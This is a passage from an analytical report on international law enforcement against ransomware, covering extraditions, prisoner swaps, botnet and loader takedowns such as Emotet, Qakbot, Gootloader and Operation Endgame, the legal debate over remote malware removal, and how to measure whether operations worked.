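American prosecutors can ask a court to seal charges, which keeps them secret until an arrest. A grand jury in Texas indicted Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, in August 2021, less than six weeks after the Kaseya attack. Ukraine could not have extradited him. On 8 October he crossed into Poland, where border guards arrested him at the United States' request. The United States unsealed the indictment a month later, and Poland extradited him in March 2022. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay $16 million to victims.

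A government can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, for a red notice when a suspect might turn up anywhere. A red notice is a request to police worldwide to locate a person and hold him for extradition. Each country decides under its own law how to respond, because the notice is not an international arrest warrant. Most red notices are visible only to police, but Russia is a member of Interpol, so a notice that every member can read may reach a suspect sheltered there. Governments can limit which members see the notice or send a request directly to the countries where they expect him.

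A full extradition request takes time to prepare, and a traveller may leave within hours. Many treaties therefore allow a provisional arrest on a short request. The requesting country then has a fixed period, often 40 to 60 days, to send the full papers. A local court typically checks that it has the right person and that the alleged conduct is also a crime under local law. The suspect can appeal, and a minister often makes the final decision.

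Israeli police arrested Rostislav Panev, the LockBit developer, in August 2024 after a provisional arrest request from the United States. He was a citizen of both Israel and Russia, but Israel, unlike Russia, can extradite its own citizens. The charges stayed sealed until December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Dual Russian And Israeli National As Developer Of Lockbit Ransomware*. Israel extradited him to New Jersey on 13 March 2025, and a judge there ordered him held until trial, according to the department's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*.

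### Escapes and prisoner swaps

A suspect arrested abroad can still escape before reaching court. Spanish police arrested Maksim Silnikau, the Belarusian founder of the ransomware service Ransom Cartel, in July 2023. He fled before Spain could extradite him but was caught trying to cross from Poland into Belarus, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026). He then agreed to extradition.

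Russia can also negotiate for a suspect's return. French police detained Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025 because American prosecutors accused him of involvement in a ransomware group. On 8 January 2026 France exchanged him for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher whom Russia had sentenced to three years under its "foreign agent" laws, according to The Record's *Basketball player arrested for alleged ransomware ties freed in Russia-France prisoner swap*. The French and Russian governments had both signalled that they wanted to resume dialogue, as Touitou and Cornu report in *French Researcher Back in France After Prisoner Swap With Russia* (2026). The exchange prevented an American trial that could have convicted Kasatkin or cleared him.

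Even convicted criminals may be sent home in prisoner exchanges. Russia recovered the hackers Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin in an August 2024 exchange and the money launderer Alexander Vinnik in another in February 2025. Russia had earlier opened its own case against Vinnik to stop his extradition to the United States, and it dropped the case once he was home. Recorded Future argues that such exchanges weaken deterrence for important criminals. Seleznev's father was a member of parliament, and Klyushin's company had Kremlin contracts. An ordinary affiliate has less reason to expect a rescue, though Kasatkin's case suggests that two governments may also trade a suspect simply because he is available when they want a deal.

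### The trials of 2026

American courts sentenced several ransomware criminals in the second half of 2026. Silnikau received the longest sentence, 16 years. His group had attacked at least 18 companies and caused at least $6.7 million in damage. One victim, a start-up developing surgical robots, had to stop work for two months.

| Person and group | Arrested | Extradited | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
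| Silnikau, Ransom Cartel | Spain, July 2023, and later Poland | August 2024 | 16 years |
| Lytvynenko, Conti | Ireland, July 2023 | October 2025 | 4 years |
| Vardanyan, Ryuk | Ukraine | July 2025 | 2 years |
| Stryzhak, Nefilim and Hive | Spain, June 2024 | April 2025 | 5 years 10 months |

Oleksii Lytvynenko, the Conti developer, was sentenced to four years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy*, 2026). The dates of his arrest and extradition come from the news aggregator Particle.news (*Conti Developer Pleads Guilty in U.S. to Wire‑Fraud Conspiracy*, 2026). If they are right, his extradition took 27 months, compared with five for Vasinskyi and seven for Panev.

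Evgenii Ptitsyn, a Russian administrator of the Phobos group, has pleaded guilty after South Korea extradited him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Ransomware Administrator Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*. Phobos extorted more than $39 million from over 1,000 victims.

Other countries can also hold their own trials. In September 2026 a Zurich court sentenced a 52-year-old Ukrainian to 12 years and nine months. According to Cluley (2026), in *Ukrainian ransomware developer jailed for nearly 13 years*, the court found that he was the lead developer of three kinds of ransomware, including LockerGoga, which had crippled the aluminium company Norsk Hydro. He had been living near Basel, so Swiss police did not have to wait for him to travel. Similarly, Greig notes in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* (2026) that Artem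 Stryzhak was living in Barcelona while he attacked companies.

None of the four men in the table is Russian. Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* (July 2026) called it relatively rare for Russian hackers to be detained abroad. But The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) reported extraditions from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand within about three months, in cases of malware, bank fraud and hacking. One of the alleged AudiA6 administrators arrested in Georgia is also Russian.

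### Secret or public charges

Sealed charges work only if the suspect still travels or lives abroad. If prosecutors had published Vasinskyi's indictment in August 2021, he would probably have stayed in Ukraine. But while charges are sealed, the group's victims and partners learn nothing from them, and governments can't sanction the suspect or offer a public reward for him without revealing their interest. He can also keep working while they wait for him to travel, which he may never do.

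Publishing the charges confines a suspect to countries that won't extradite him, but it may do little to shame him. Recorded Future found that several criminals whom police had named during Operation Endgame, a campaign against malware suppliers, kept their accounts on the forums where they did business. A user on one forum wrote that the risk of decades in prison made honest work look better, while others replied that in poorer countries crime still paid more.

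Naming one member may also warn the rest, but Panev was still in Israel when police arrested him three months after the United States named Khoroshev. Panev may have felt safe because prosecutors had not named him. This is only one case, but it suggests prosecutors can publicly charge a leader in Russia while keeping charges against his associates abroad secret.

Keeping charges sealed at first therefore makes sense when a suspect has a home or family, or regularly takes holidays, outside the country that shelters him, but it gains little if he never leaves Russia. Prosecutors can also unseal the remaining charges after the first arrest, since that arrest will alert the other suspects anyway. When they announced Vasinskyi's capture, they unsealed the charges against Yevgeniy Polyanin, another alleged REvil affiliate, who was still at large.

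### How many have been caught

No complete count of ransomware suspects exists, but a few cases allow a rough estimate:

| Public US cases | Charged | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, New Jersey, to March 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| REvil, announced November 2021 | 2 | 1 |
| Nefilim, Stryzhak and Volodymyr Tymoshchuk | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 5 |

That is 45 per cent, which is probably too high because each of these cases includes at least one arrest and the total omits people still at large under sealed charges. Five such people would lower the rate to 31 per cent. Germany has had less success with Conti and Trickbot. Of five suspects it publicly named in 2024 and 2025, only one had reportedly been arrested by autumn 2025, and that was in Russia.

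Most ransomware criminals never face public charges. LockBit had 194 affiliates before its takedown. The New Jersey cases cover five affiliates and two developers. Only two of those five affiliates were in custody, about 1 per cent of the 194. Other countries have arrested a few more.

Where the LockBit suspects lived affected their chances of arrest more than their nationality did. All three in custody had Russian citizenship, but police found them in Canada, the United States and Israel. The four still at large were Russians whom no cooperating country had been able to arrest.

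## Disrupting the suppliers ransomware groups depend on

A ransomware criminal who never leaves Russia still needs hacked computers, servers and malware that antivirus programs don't recognise. He often buys them from other criminals, and one supplier can serve many ransomware groups. Police have therefore tried to shut suppliers down, hoping to weaken all their customers at once.

### What the suppliers sell

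The operator of a loader infects computers in bulk, often through spam email, joins them into a botnet, and then charges other criminals to install their malware on them. Access brokers sell access to fewer but more carefully chosen networks.

Both need servers to send commands and collect stolen data, which they can rent from bulletproof hosts. Proxy networks pass a criminal's traffic through other people's computers or home routers, so a victim's records show an uninvolved household's internet address.

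Malware developers also want to know whether antivirus software will detect their code, but testing it on an ordinary antivirus program is risky because the program may send suspicious files to the antivirus company. *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware* (Uren, 2025) describes AVCheck, a subscription service that ran the major antivirus programs with this reporting turned off. Customers altered their code until no program detected it. Dutch, American and Finnish authorities closed AVCheck in May 2025, after it had operated for more than a decade.

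Several ransomware groups can share one supplier, as they did with the loader Qakbot. In a warrant application, the Justice Department (2023) listed Conti, REvil, Black Basta and three other ransomware groups among its users. Qakbot had infected about 700,000 computers worldwide. Records on an administrator's computer linked Qakbot's fees to about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

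Qakbot's administrators could also earn far more than the few hundred dollars that access to a network typically costs. They received about $48,000 in connection with one Conti attack, in which the victim paid a ransom of about $100,000. If such large shares were common, suppliers would earn much more from ransomware than the 2 per cent or less that Chainalysis traced to access brokers.

### Cutting infected computers off

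Seizing a botnet's servers leaves the malware on victims' computers. If the operators can bring back a server that the malware is programmed to contact, they regain control of those computers. To prevent this, police have used botnets' own update systems to detach the infected machines.

In January 2021, police disrupted Emotet, a loader that had once disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks. The Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) explains the method. Infected computers contacted Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes. Police outside the United States gained access to some of these servers and replaced an Emotet file with their own. Computers that downloaded it received new encryption keys and a list of police servers in place of the criminals' list. The police servers recorded each computer's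 internet address, so that somebody could warn the owner, but passed on no commands.

The FBI prepared a similar operation against Qakbot in August 2023, with an extra step. Some infected computers relayed messages for the rest, so the FBI planned to replace the software on these relays first and lock the administrators out. The relays would then direct the other computers to an FBI server, which would send them a program that disconnected them from the botnet.

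This method reaches only computers that are switched on and contact the right server. By 19 February 2021, about 2,000 American computers had received the Emotet file, out of more than 45,000 that appeared to be infected. The larger number may include some machines twice, because a computer's internet address can change. Neither the Emotet file nor the Qakbot program removed ransomware or other malware that criminals had already installed.

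### The Gootloader operation

Gootloader targeted people looking for legal documents, especially American lawyers. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) describes how its administrator broke into websites built with the publishing program WordPress and filled them with pages matching obscure searches. These included searches for contract clauses used in a particular jurisdiction and questions such as why it is illegal to drive without shoes. The pages appeared in search results next to legitimate ones, and visitors who downloaded the promised document installed Gootloader instead. Its operators then sold ransomware criminals access to the infected computers.

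Police in several countries acted against the Gootloader malware in November 2026 as part of Operation Endgame, a long-running campaign against malware suppliers. They removed malicious code from 681 WordPress sites to stop them infecting visitors, according to Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*. They also took down 218 domains and 14 servers used to spread and control the malware. The servers were all in the Netherlands, according to Teige's *Denmark Hits a Ransomware Network* (2026).

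Cleaning a website does not remove malware from computers it has already infected, so the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organisation, worked with internet providers to find those computers and warn their owners.

The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018 and at least 44 American ransomware victims, who lost about $28.8 million. That is about one known American victim for every 570 infections, with an average loss of about $655,000. The FBI describes a similar total as ransom payments, so it is unclear whether the $28.8 million includes repair costs.

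The clean-up was probably incomplete. By October the FBI had identified more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites, so the police cleaned at most about two-thirds of them, though some owners may have fixed their own. The administrator had broken in with stolen passwords and could do so again on any site whose owner didn't change the password.

An operation in June 2026 against another loader, SocGholish, had the same weakness. Police cleaned 14,971 sites, and the FBI counted 1,509 still active between April and July. That period began before the operation, so the count doesn't show how many sites the police missed or the criminals reinfected.

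### Permission to change other people's computers

American police usually need a warrant to enter a victim's computer. Since 2016, Rule 41 has allowed one warrant to cover hacked computers across the country. The Justice Department had argued that without this change, it would be impossible to coordinate warrants in all 94 districts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

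Police must show probable cause to get a warrant and generally have 14 days to carry it out. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but a notice on the FBI's website may be enough. In the Qakbot case, prosecutors asked to delay notification for 30 days so that the administrators would not find out and destroy evidence.

The rule lets police search computers and "seize or copy" information, but it doesn't mention deleting or replacing software. Prosecutors argue that malware is evidence of a crime or a tool for committing one, so police can seize it just as they could seize a burglar's crowbar. They have used this argument to justify changing the software on innocent people's computers.

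Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, objects that these warrants are used to protect computers rather than investigate suspects. One judge hears only the government's side and doesn't have to consider whether the operation will work or what it might break. Edgar, a former White House privacy official, also fears that the government could use the same theory to delete other software, such as encrypted messaging programs, if Congress made it illegal. The legal scholar James Dempsey wrote that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" in 2021, when the FBI deleted malware from private email servers whose owners were not suspected of anything.

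A commentator quoted by The Washington Times (2019) replied that a search warrant has never required the owner of the place to be a criminal. That is true, but it answers only the objection to searching innocent people's property, not the objection to altering it. A better defence is that the operations seem to have done no harm so far, which Edgar acknowledges. The FBI also told the judge in the Qakbot case that it had tested its software extensively.

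Edgar wants Congress to allow remote removal only from hijacked devices, and only where voluntary methods have failed. Judges could seek independent technical advice, and the government would have to report mistakes. These rules would probably still have allowed the Gootloader clean-up, and they would let a court check the FBI's claims about its own software.

Voluntary methods can greatly shrink a botnet. In 2011 the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of American computers infected with the Coreflood botnet, and the providers sent their customers warnings and removal tools. The number of infected machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. That was a much larger reduction than the Emotet file produced in its first few weeks, but the remaining botnet was still big.

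### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame began in May 2024 by targeting loaders and later expanded to other suppliers, including those behind password-stealing programs. The table draws on the campaign's own record, *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, and on *Operation Endgame* (2026) by Spamhaus, one of the campaign's private partners.

| Round | Main targets | Reported results |
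|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Four arrests, 16 searches |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, Trickbot, Bumblebee, Latrodectus, WarmCookie | About 300 servers, 650 domains, warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers, one arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains |
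| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

Police have had to act against some malware more than once. They attacked Bumblebee and Trickbot in 2024 and again a year later. They seized StealC servers in June 2026 and found another 102 in November. DanaBot had also resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Uren acknowledges that malware operators often recover but approves of repeated action because it keeps them under pressure.

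Seized servers also help police find a supplier's customers. The operator of SmokeLoader, known as Superstar, kept a database of people who had paid him to install their malware. Police obtained it in the first round and used it to trace some of these customers. Officers detained or questioned five and visited others. The customers' aims ranged from watching people's webcams to deploying ransomware.

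Recovering stolen passwords is also useful because it could prevent some ransomware attacks if the owners change them in time. A stolen password still works after police seize the server that stored it, and the criminals may have sold it already. In November 2026 police found about 6.4 million sets of victims' credentials. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that police planned to share them with services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether criminals have their details.

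Endgame also tries to unsettle criminals. It calls its rounds "seasons" and publishes short videos with Russian subtitles. One, in the style of a Japanese cartoon, mocks DanaBot's administrators for infecting their own computers. Another encourages criminals to give up crime. In November 2026 the campaign used its website to tell Russian readers about a fourth season and ask who was hiding the biggest secret. The videos are partly meant to persuade criminals to inform on each other, but the number who have done so is not publicly known.

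Recorded Future found that ransomware services vetted recruits more strictly after Endgame began and that criminals moved to closed or decentralised communication channels. These precautions slow recruitment but make groups harder for police to infiltrate. Endgame may not be the main cause, because police had published LockBit's list of affiliates only three months before the first round.

Some malware suppliers now depend less on domains that police can seize. The FBI describes a campaign called ClearFake, active in September 2026, in which hacked websites load malicious code from programs on a blockchain. Police can still clean the websites, but they can't take the code offline by seizing a server.

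### Action against hosting firms

A bulletproof host may ignore the police, but it often relies on law-abiding companies for its internet addresses, equipment and internet connection. Investigators start with the addresses of servers used in attacks and find out who rents them. If the servers are in a cooperative country, police can seize them, as they did with Gootloader's in the Netherlands. Otherwise, governments can sanction the host, which obliges companies in the sanctioning country to stop doing business with it.

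The US sanctioned Funnull, a company based in the Philippines that bought internet addresses from major cloud companies and resold them to criminals, mostly for investment scams rather than ransomware. Uren reports that the US government linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam websites reported to the FBI. Funnull would have found it harder to supply so many sites if the cloud companies had refused to deal with it.

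Britain's sanctions on the Russian host ZServers also covered its British front company. A front company can rent equipment from businesses that would turn away a known criminal host. Sanctioning it prevents this, but the people behind it can register another company, so sanctions work only as long as suppliers can recognise the customer. The exchange Garantex, for example, allegedly went on renting servers from an American provider after being sanctioned.

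### Emotet's return

Emotet came back in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown. Its operators could install a new version on machines already infected with Trickbot, so they did not need to recover the computers police had detached.

Trickbot was available to rebuild Emotet because it had survived two attacks the year before. Cyber Command had tried to disrupt it, and Microsoft had obtained a court order against it under computer-crime and intellectual-property law. Edgar warns that a botnet can re-form from infected machines that police miss. Emotet's return shows that a botnet can also be rebuilt through another supplier, even if police clean every machine. This is a good reason to attack several loaders at once, as Endgame does.

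The takedown still kept Emotet from its customers for ten months. Some victims probably escaped an attack in that time, but some customers could have switched to Trickbot or Qakbot. Recorded Future lists Emotet among Endgame's targets, so police still considered it worth pursuing more than three years after the takedown.

### Suppliers compared with brands

Closing a supplier affects more groups than discrediting a brand, but it doesn't necessarily affect more ransom income. The $58 million in ransoms linked to Qakbot comes to about $3 million a month, while LockBit averaged about $10 million a month before its takedown. Qakbot's records may be incomplete, but the loader served six ransomware groups and still seems to have contributed to less extortion than one large brand. Affiliates can also break in without a loader, for example by exploiting software flaws.

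A loader's operator can also recover more easily than a ransomware brand because, as Trend Micro argued, he depends less on customers' trust. Rebuilding a botnet takes time, but the operators of both Emotet and DanaBot did it. A single operation against a supplier is therefore likely to achieve less than one against a brand, unless police keep repeating it.

Disrupting suppliers can stop an attack before anyone steals or encrypts data, whereas a decryption key helps only afterwards. Discrediting a ransomware group's brand can even hurt victims who have already paid, as the Change Healthcare case suggests.

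But operations against suppliers are more likely to affect innocent people. The infected WordPress sites belonged to restaurants, car repair shops and other ordinary businesses, and a mistake in the police's software could have broken the sites. A hosting firm may also have lawful customers who lose their websites when police seize its servers. LockBit's panel had no lawful users, so police could shut it down without this risk.

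## Measuring whether an operation worked

On the day an operation ends, police can count the servers they seized, but they may need months to find out whether it prevented any attacks. Many victims tell no one they were attacked, so nobody knows how many ransomware attacks take place, and analysts have to rely on indirect measures. Each of these measures can make a failed operation look successful or a successful one look like a failure.

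### Five measures

| Measure | Sign of success | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leak-site posts | Fewer names | Groups mainly list victims who did not pay |
| Payments | Less money | Early totals are too low and leave out repair costs |
| Group survival | The site closes for good | The same people may return under a new name |
| Affiliates lost | Fewer active accounts | Those who leave may have earned nothing, or may join a competitor |
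| Victims helped | More keys delivered | Police can reach only the victims they know about |

Sadayappan and colleagues warn against using leak sites alone to judge how many attacks take place. Suppose a group attacks 1,000 organisations a year and lists every one that refuses to pay. If 60 per cent pay one year and only 30 per cent pay the next, the number listed rises from 400 to 700, an increase of 75 per cent, even though the number of attacks is the same.

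The posts also differ in seriousness. FunkSec had the busiest leak site between December 2024 and January 2025, but many of its attacks seem to have done little more than steal data from websites. Criminals using the name Babuk 2.0 invented some victims and reposted others. Small firms rarely appear on leak sites because attackers build their reputation on large ones, as the researcher Tom Meurs explained in Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*.

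Payment totals leave out the harm to victims who refuse to pay. The casino company MGM did not pay its attackers but put its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Average payments are also unstable. According to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*, the average among Coveware's clients fell by 66 per cent to about $377,000 in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it rose by 176 per cent, while the median halved. A police operation could therefore seem to have succeeded or failed depending on which of these changes it happened to precede.

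The number of victims helped is the most direct measure, but a count of recovered keys can exaggerate it. Meurs, who spent four years working with Dutch police cyber teams, described a case in which police recovered about 200 keys from one group but could give them only to victims who had reported the attack.

### The record of 17 interventions

In 2024 Meurs and colleagues published what they describe as the first evaluation of ransomware interventions based on leak-site data. They used records of 12,250 victims whom 134 groups listed between December 2019 and March 2024. To find interventions against these groups, they ran 670 Google searches, pairing each group with arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency freezes, decryptors and leak-site takedowns in turn. They also interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security specialists.

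Of the 29 interventions found, 12 came after the group had already stopped or rebranded, so only 17 were usable. After these 17, the groups continued eight times, stopped seven times and rebranded twice.

| Intervention | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decryptor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown | 1 | 2 | 0 |
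| Takedown with arrests, a decryptor or both | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Nine of the 13 specialists had expected leak-site takedowns to have only a symbolic effect. Meurs and colleagues thought the results were more encouraging. They recommended frequent small operations instead of occasional large ones, with varied methods so that criminals can't prepare.

Computer Weekly later reported that Dutch police disrupt about half of the groups they target. That figure apparently comes from the same research, but the Netherlands took part in only six of the 29 interventions, while the United States took part in 20. Ukrainian activists carried out one of the takedowns.

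### How strong the evidence is

Seven out of 17 is 41 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 64 per cent, so the data fit both a fairly poor success rate and a good one.

Even this range assumes 17 separate cases, but Egregor, Cl0p and LockBit each appear twice. Police arrested Egregor affiliates on 10 February 2021 and took down the group's site six days later, and the study counts these as two stops. It also counts DarkSide and Hive as stopped, although it lists them as having rebranded as BlackMatter and Hunters International. The researchers accepted the claim that Hunters International had only bought Hive's code, and they were unsure whether police had been involved in DarkSide's takedown. The study lists another group as stopping after sanctions, but by its own dates all five sanctions came after the group's last listed victim.

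A stricter count would merge the two Egregor cases, drop the sanction and treat DarkSide and Hive as rebrandings. That leaves three stops in 15 cases, or 20 per cent, with an interval of about 7 to 45 per cent. Others might classify Hive differently, but the result shouldn't depend so heavily on a few decisions like this.

The statistical test is also weak. Meurs and colleagues tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, which it had to be, since some groups did stop. But ransomware groups also close without police action. The study cites Chainalysis estimates that the average type of ransomware lasted 265 days in 2020 and 70 days in 2022. A more useful test would compare the groups that police acted against with similar groups they left alone.

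Finding similar groups is difficult because police choose their targets. The study found that groups with many victims, especially those with many large victims, were more likely to face an intervention. Such groups may have more money to rebuild with, or more internal quarrels, than the groups police ignore. Police may also act when a group is at its peak, and its numbers might have fallen without the operation.

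Groups rebranded after an intervention in two of 17 cases. The researchers concluded that groups typically don't rebrand, because two cases were too few to differ significantly from zero. But a sample of this size is also compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

The groups that continued seemed to attack fewer victims afterwards, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.143). If interventions had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The study also compared total victims before and after each intervention, although the two periods could differ greatly in length. LockBit had 1,574 victims before Operation Cronos and 19 afterwards, a fall of 99 per cent, but the data ended 13 days after the takedown.

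Daily rates give a fairer comparison. LockBit listed 672 victims in the 250 days between an affiliate's arrest in June 2023 and the takedown, or 2.7 a day. It listed 19 in the next 13 days, or 1.5 a day, a fall of 46 per cent. Researchers could follow Cl0p for almost three years after the arrests of June 2021, and its total rose from 66 victims to 464.

Meurs has since used a better design in *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (2025), following the leak sites of 176 groups until March 2025. He first estimated how likely each group was to face a police operation or an internal dispute, which helps to correct for the way police choose targets. He then used a Cox model, which compares groups whose sites closed at a given age with groups whose sites were still running at that age. Groups that had faced no intervention could therefore serve as a comparison.

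Police operations and internal disputes each shortened the life of a leak site, and the combination had the strongest effect. This is better evidence that intervention matters than the 2024 study provided. The two effects are still hard to separate, because a police operation can start a dispute, as the accusations against LockBitSupp showed. Affiliates may also continue their attacks after a leak site closes.

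### Judging an operation on four dimensions

In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, published by the research organisation Virtual Routes and RUSI, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose a framework for comparing operations. Its four dimensions roughly cover how badly an operation hurts its target (severity), how much of the criminal business it reaches (scope), how long the damage lasts (longevity and reversibility) and what other people learn from it (signalling value). The framework also separates effects on one group from effects on ransomware as a whole, and Smeets and colleagues warn against mistaking publicity for impact.

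Smeets and colleagues illustrate it with REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit. The assessments in this table apply their dimensions to the public record, but Smeets and colleagues did not make them.

| | Severity | Scope | Longevity | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvil | High: the group closed | One group | Some members apparently resurfaced under other names | Mixed: criminals saw the hijacking, but officials confirmed little |
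| Emotet | High: operators lost many infected computers | Every group that bought access | About ten months | Lower: a loader depends less on trust |
| Hive | High: the group lost ransoms and then its servers | One group, but about 1,300 victims received keys | The code reappeared after nine months | High: any panel might contain police |
| LockBit | High: payments fell by 79 per cent | One group, then the largest | New site in five days, partial recovery by 2026 | Very high: police published the group's secrets |

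An agency that mainly wants to help current victims would prefer the Hive operation, while one that wants affiliates to distrust their operators would prefer the LockBit one. A single score would hide this choice, whereas the framework makes it explicit. However, the framework doesn't establish what caused a group's decline, and its ratings still depend on payments, leak sites and criminals' own statements.

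### A better-measured takedown

Researchers have better data on booters, services that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters charge a few dollars a month, and their customers include gamers who want to knock opponents offline. On 14 December 2022 police seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized another 13.

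*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of seizing booter sites. Some of the researchers had worked with the police beforehand, testing and ranking the booters and recording their activity every week. The team also hosted the notice that replaced the seized sites, so they could see how many people still tried to visit. Most importantly, they had three separate collections of attack records from academic and industry monitoring, about 47 million records in total, so they did not have to rely on what the criminals published.

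More than half of the booters seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, but the new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent. The fall was statistically significant for the type of attack that booters usually carry out, so an unrelated lull is a less likely explanation, but it lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had little effect on attacks, although discussions on criminal forums suggested that users felt less safe and some operators left the business.

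The attack records suggest that the first wave of the operation worked for a few weeks. It would have looked like a failure within days if measured only by the number of websites, and like a great success if measured only by visits to the sites that returned.

The second wave is also a reason to doubt Meurs and colleagues' advice to act often and on a small scale. That wave was smaller than the first, followed less than five months later and had little measurable effect. One such wave isn't conclusive, especially since many booter customers are teenagers rather than professional extortionists.

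Police can get a control group by aiming an operation at only some potential offenders, as an earlier British campaign did. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. According to earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The difference disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Against ransomware, police could publish warnings to affiliates in one language or on one forum first, but they could not ethically withhold decryption keys from some victims.

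Ransomware is harder to count than DDoS attacks because it happens inside victims' networks. Seized panels could help, since they record victims who paid as well as those who refused. National police records are another option, but Meurs, who spent six months combining Dutch case files into one database, estimated that only 40 per cent of attacks on large and medium-sized companies become known.

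### Payments and victims since 2023

Chainalysis raises its payment totals as it identifies more wallets. It increased its 2022 figure by 24 per cent, for example. The widely reported fall of 8 per cent in 2025 compares a new estimate with a 2024 total that had already had a year to grow. Comparing estimates of the same age gives a different result:

| Year | First estimate | Change | Later estimate | Change |
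|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | | About $1.25 billion | |
| 2024 | $813 million | −26% | $892 million | −29% |
| 2025 | $820 million | +1% | About $900 million expected | +1% |

Ransomware payments fell sharply in 2024 and then levelled off. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The later estimate for 2023 follows from the 35 per cent fall that Chainalysis first reported for 2024. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* points out that the expected revision would turn the 2025 fall into a slight rise. TRM Labs separately estimated that payments held fairly steady in 2025, at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

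While payments fell, victim counts rose. Leak-site posts increased by almost 50 per cent in 2025, to a record, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. The report also gives an 8 per cent fall in payments and a payment rate of 28 per cent, but these match Chainalysis's figures for 2025, so they don't show what the victims of 2026 paid. Coveware's record-low payment rate, however, is from 2026.

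Whether attacks increased in 2025 is uncertain because it depends on how many victims paid. Chainalysis's payment rate of 28 per cent compares with 63.8 per cent in 2024, according to Computing. If both figures are right, the share of victims who refused to pay doubled from 36 to 72 per cent. If groups listed everyone who refused, a 50 per cent rise in posts would mean that attacks fell by about a quarter.

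But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers at organisations hit by ransomware, found that 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data had paid, in line with the average of the past four years. If the payment rate hardly changed, attacks rose by about as much as the posts did. Meurs told Computer Weekly that about 95 out of 100 organisations in his research had paid because they could not restore their systems.

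These sources cover different victims. Coveware's data cover companies that hire professional negotiators, Sophos's figure leaves out cases without encryption, and Meurs studied Dutch cases from several earlier years. The fall in Chainalysis's estimated payment rate from 64 to 28 per cent in one year is suspiciously steep, but Coveware also found record low payment rates in 2025. Attacks probably rose by less than 50 per cent, but the size of the increase is unknown.

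### Where the affiliates went

The takedowns of LockBit and BlackCat dispersed many affiliates but did not remove them from the business. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 51 active groups in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the ten largest groups' share of listed victims fell from 68 to 57 per cent. SC Media reported that for a time after the 2024 takedowns, the number of groups grew while the total number of listed victims stayed roughly the same, and some affiliates apparently began to work independently.

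This fragmentation did not last. By the first quarter of 2026, the number of active groups had fallen to 71, and the top ten accounted for 71 per cent of listed victims. Check Point Research argues that groups that escape police action grow by absorbing the scattered affiliates. Qilin and Akira filled much of the gap after several large competitors disappeared. However, lone attackers made up 17 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, more than any group. Check Point's count would miss a lone attacker without a leak site, so the business may be less concentrated than it looks.

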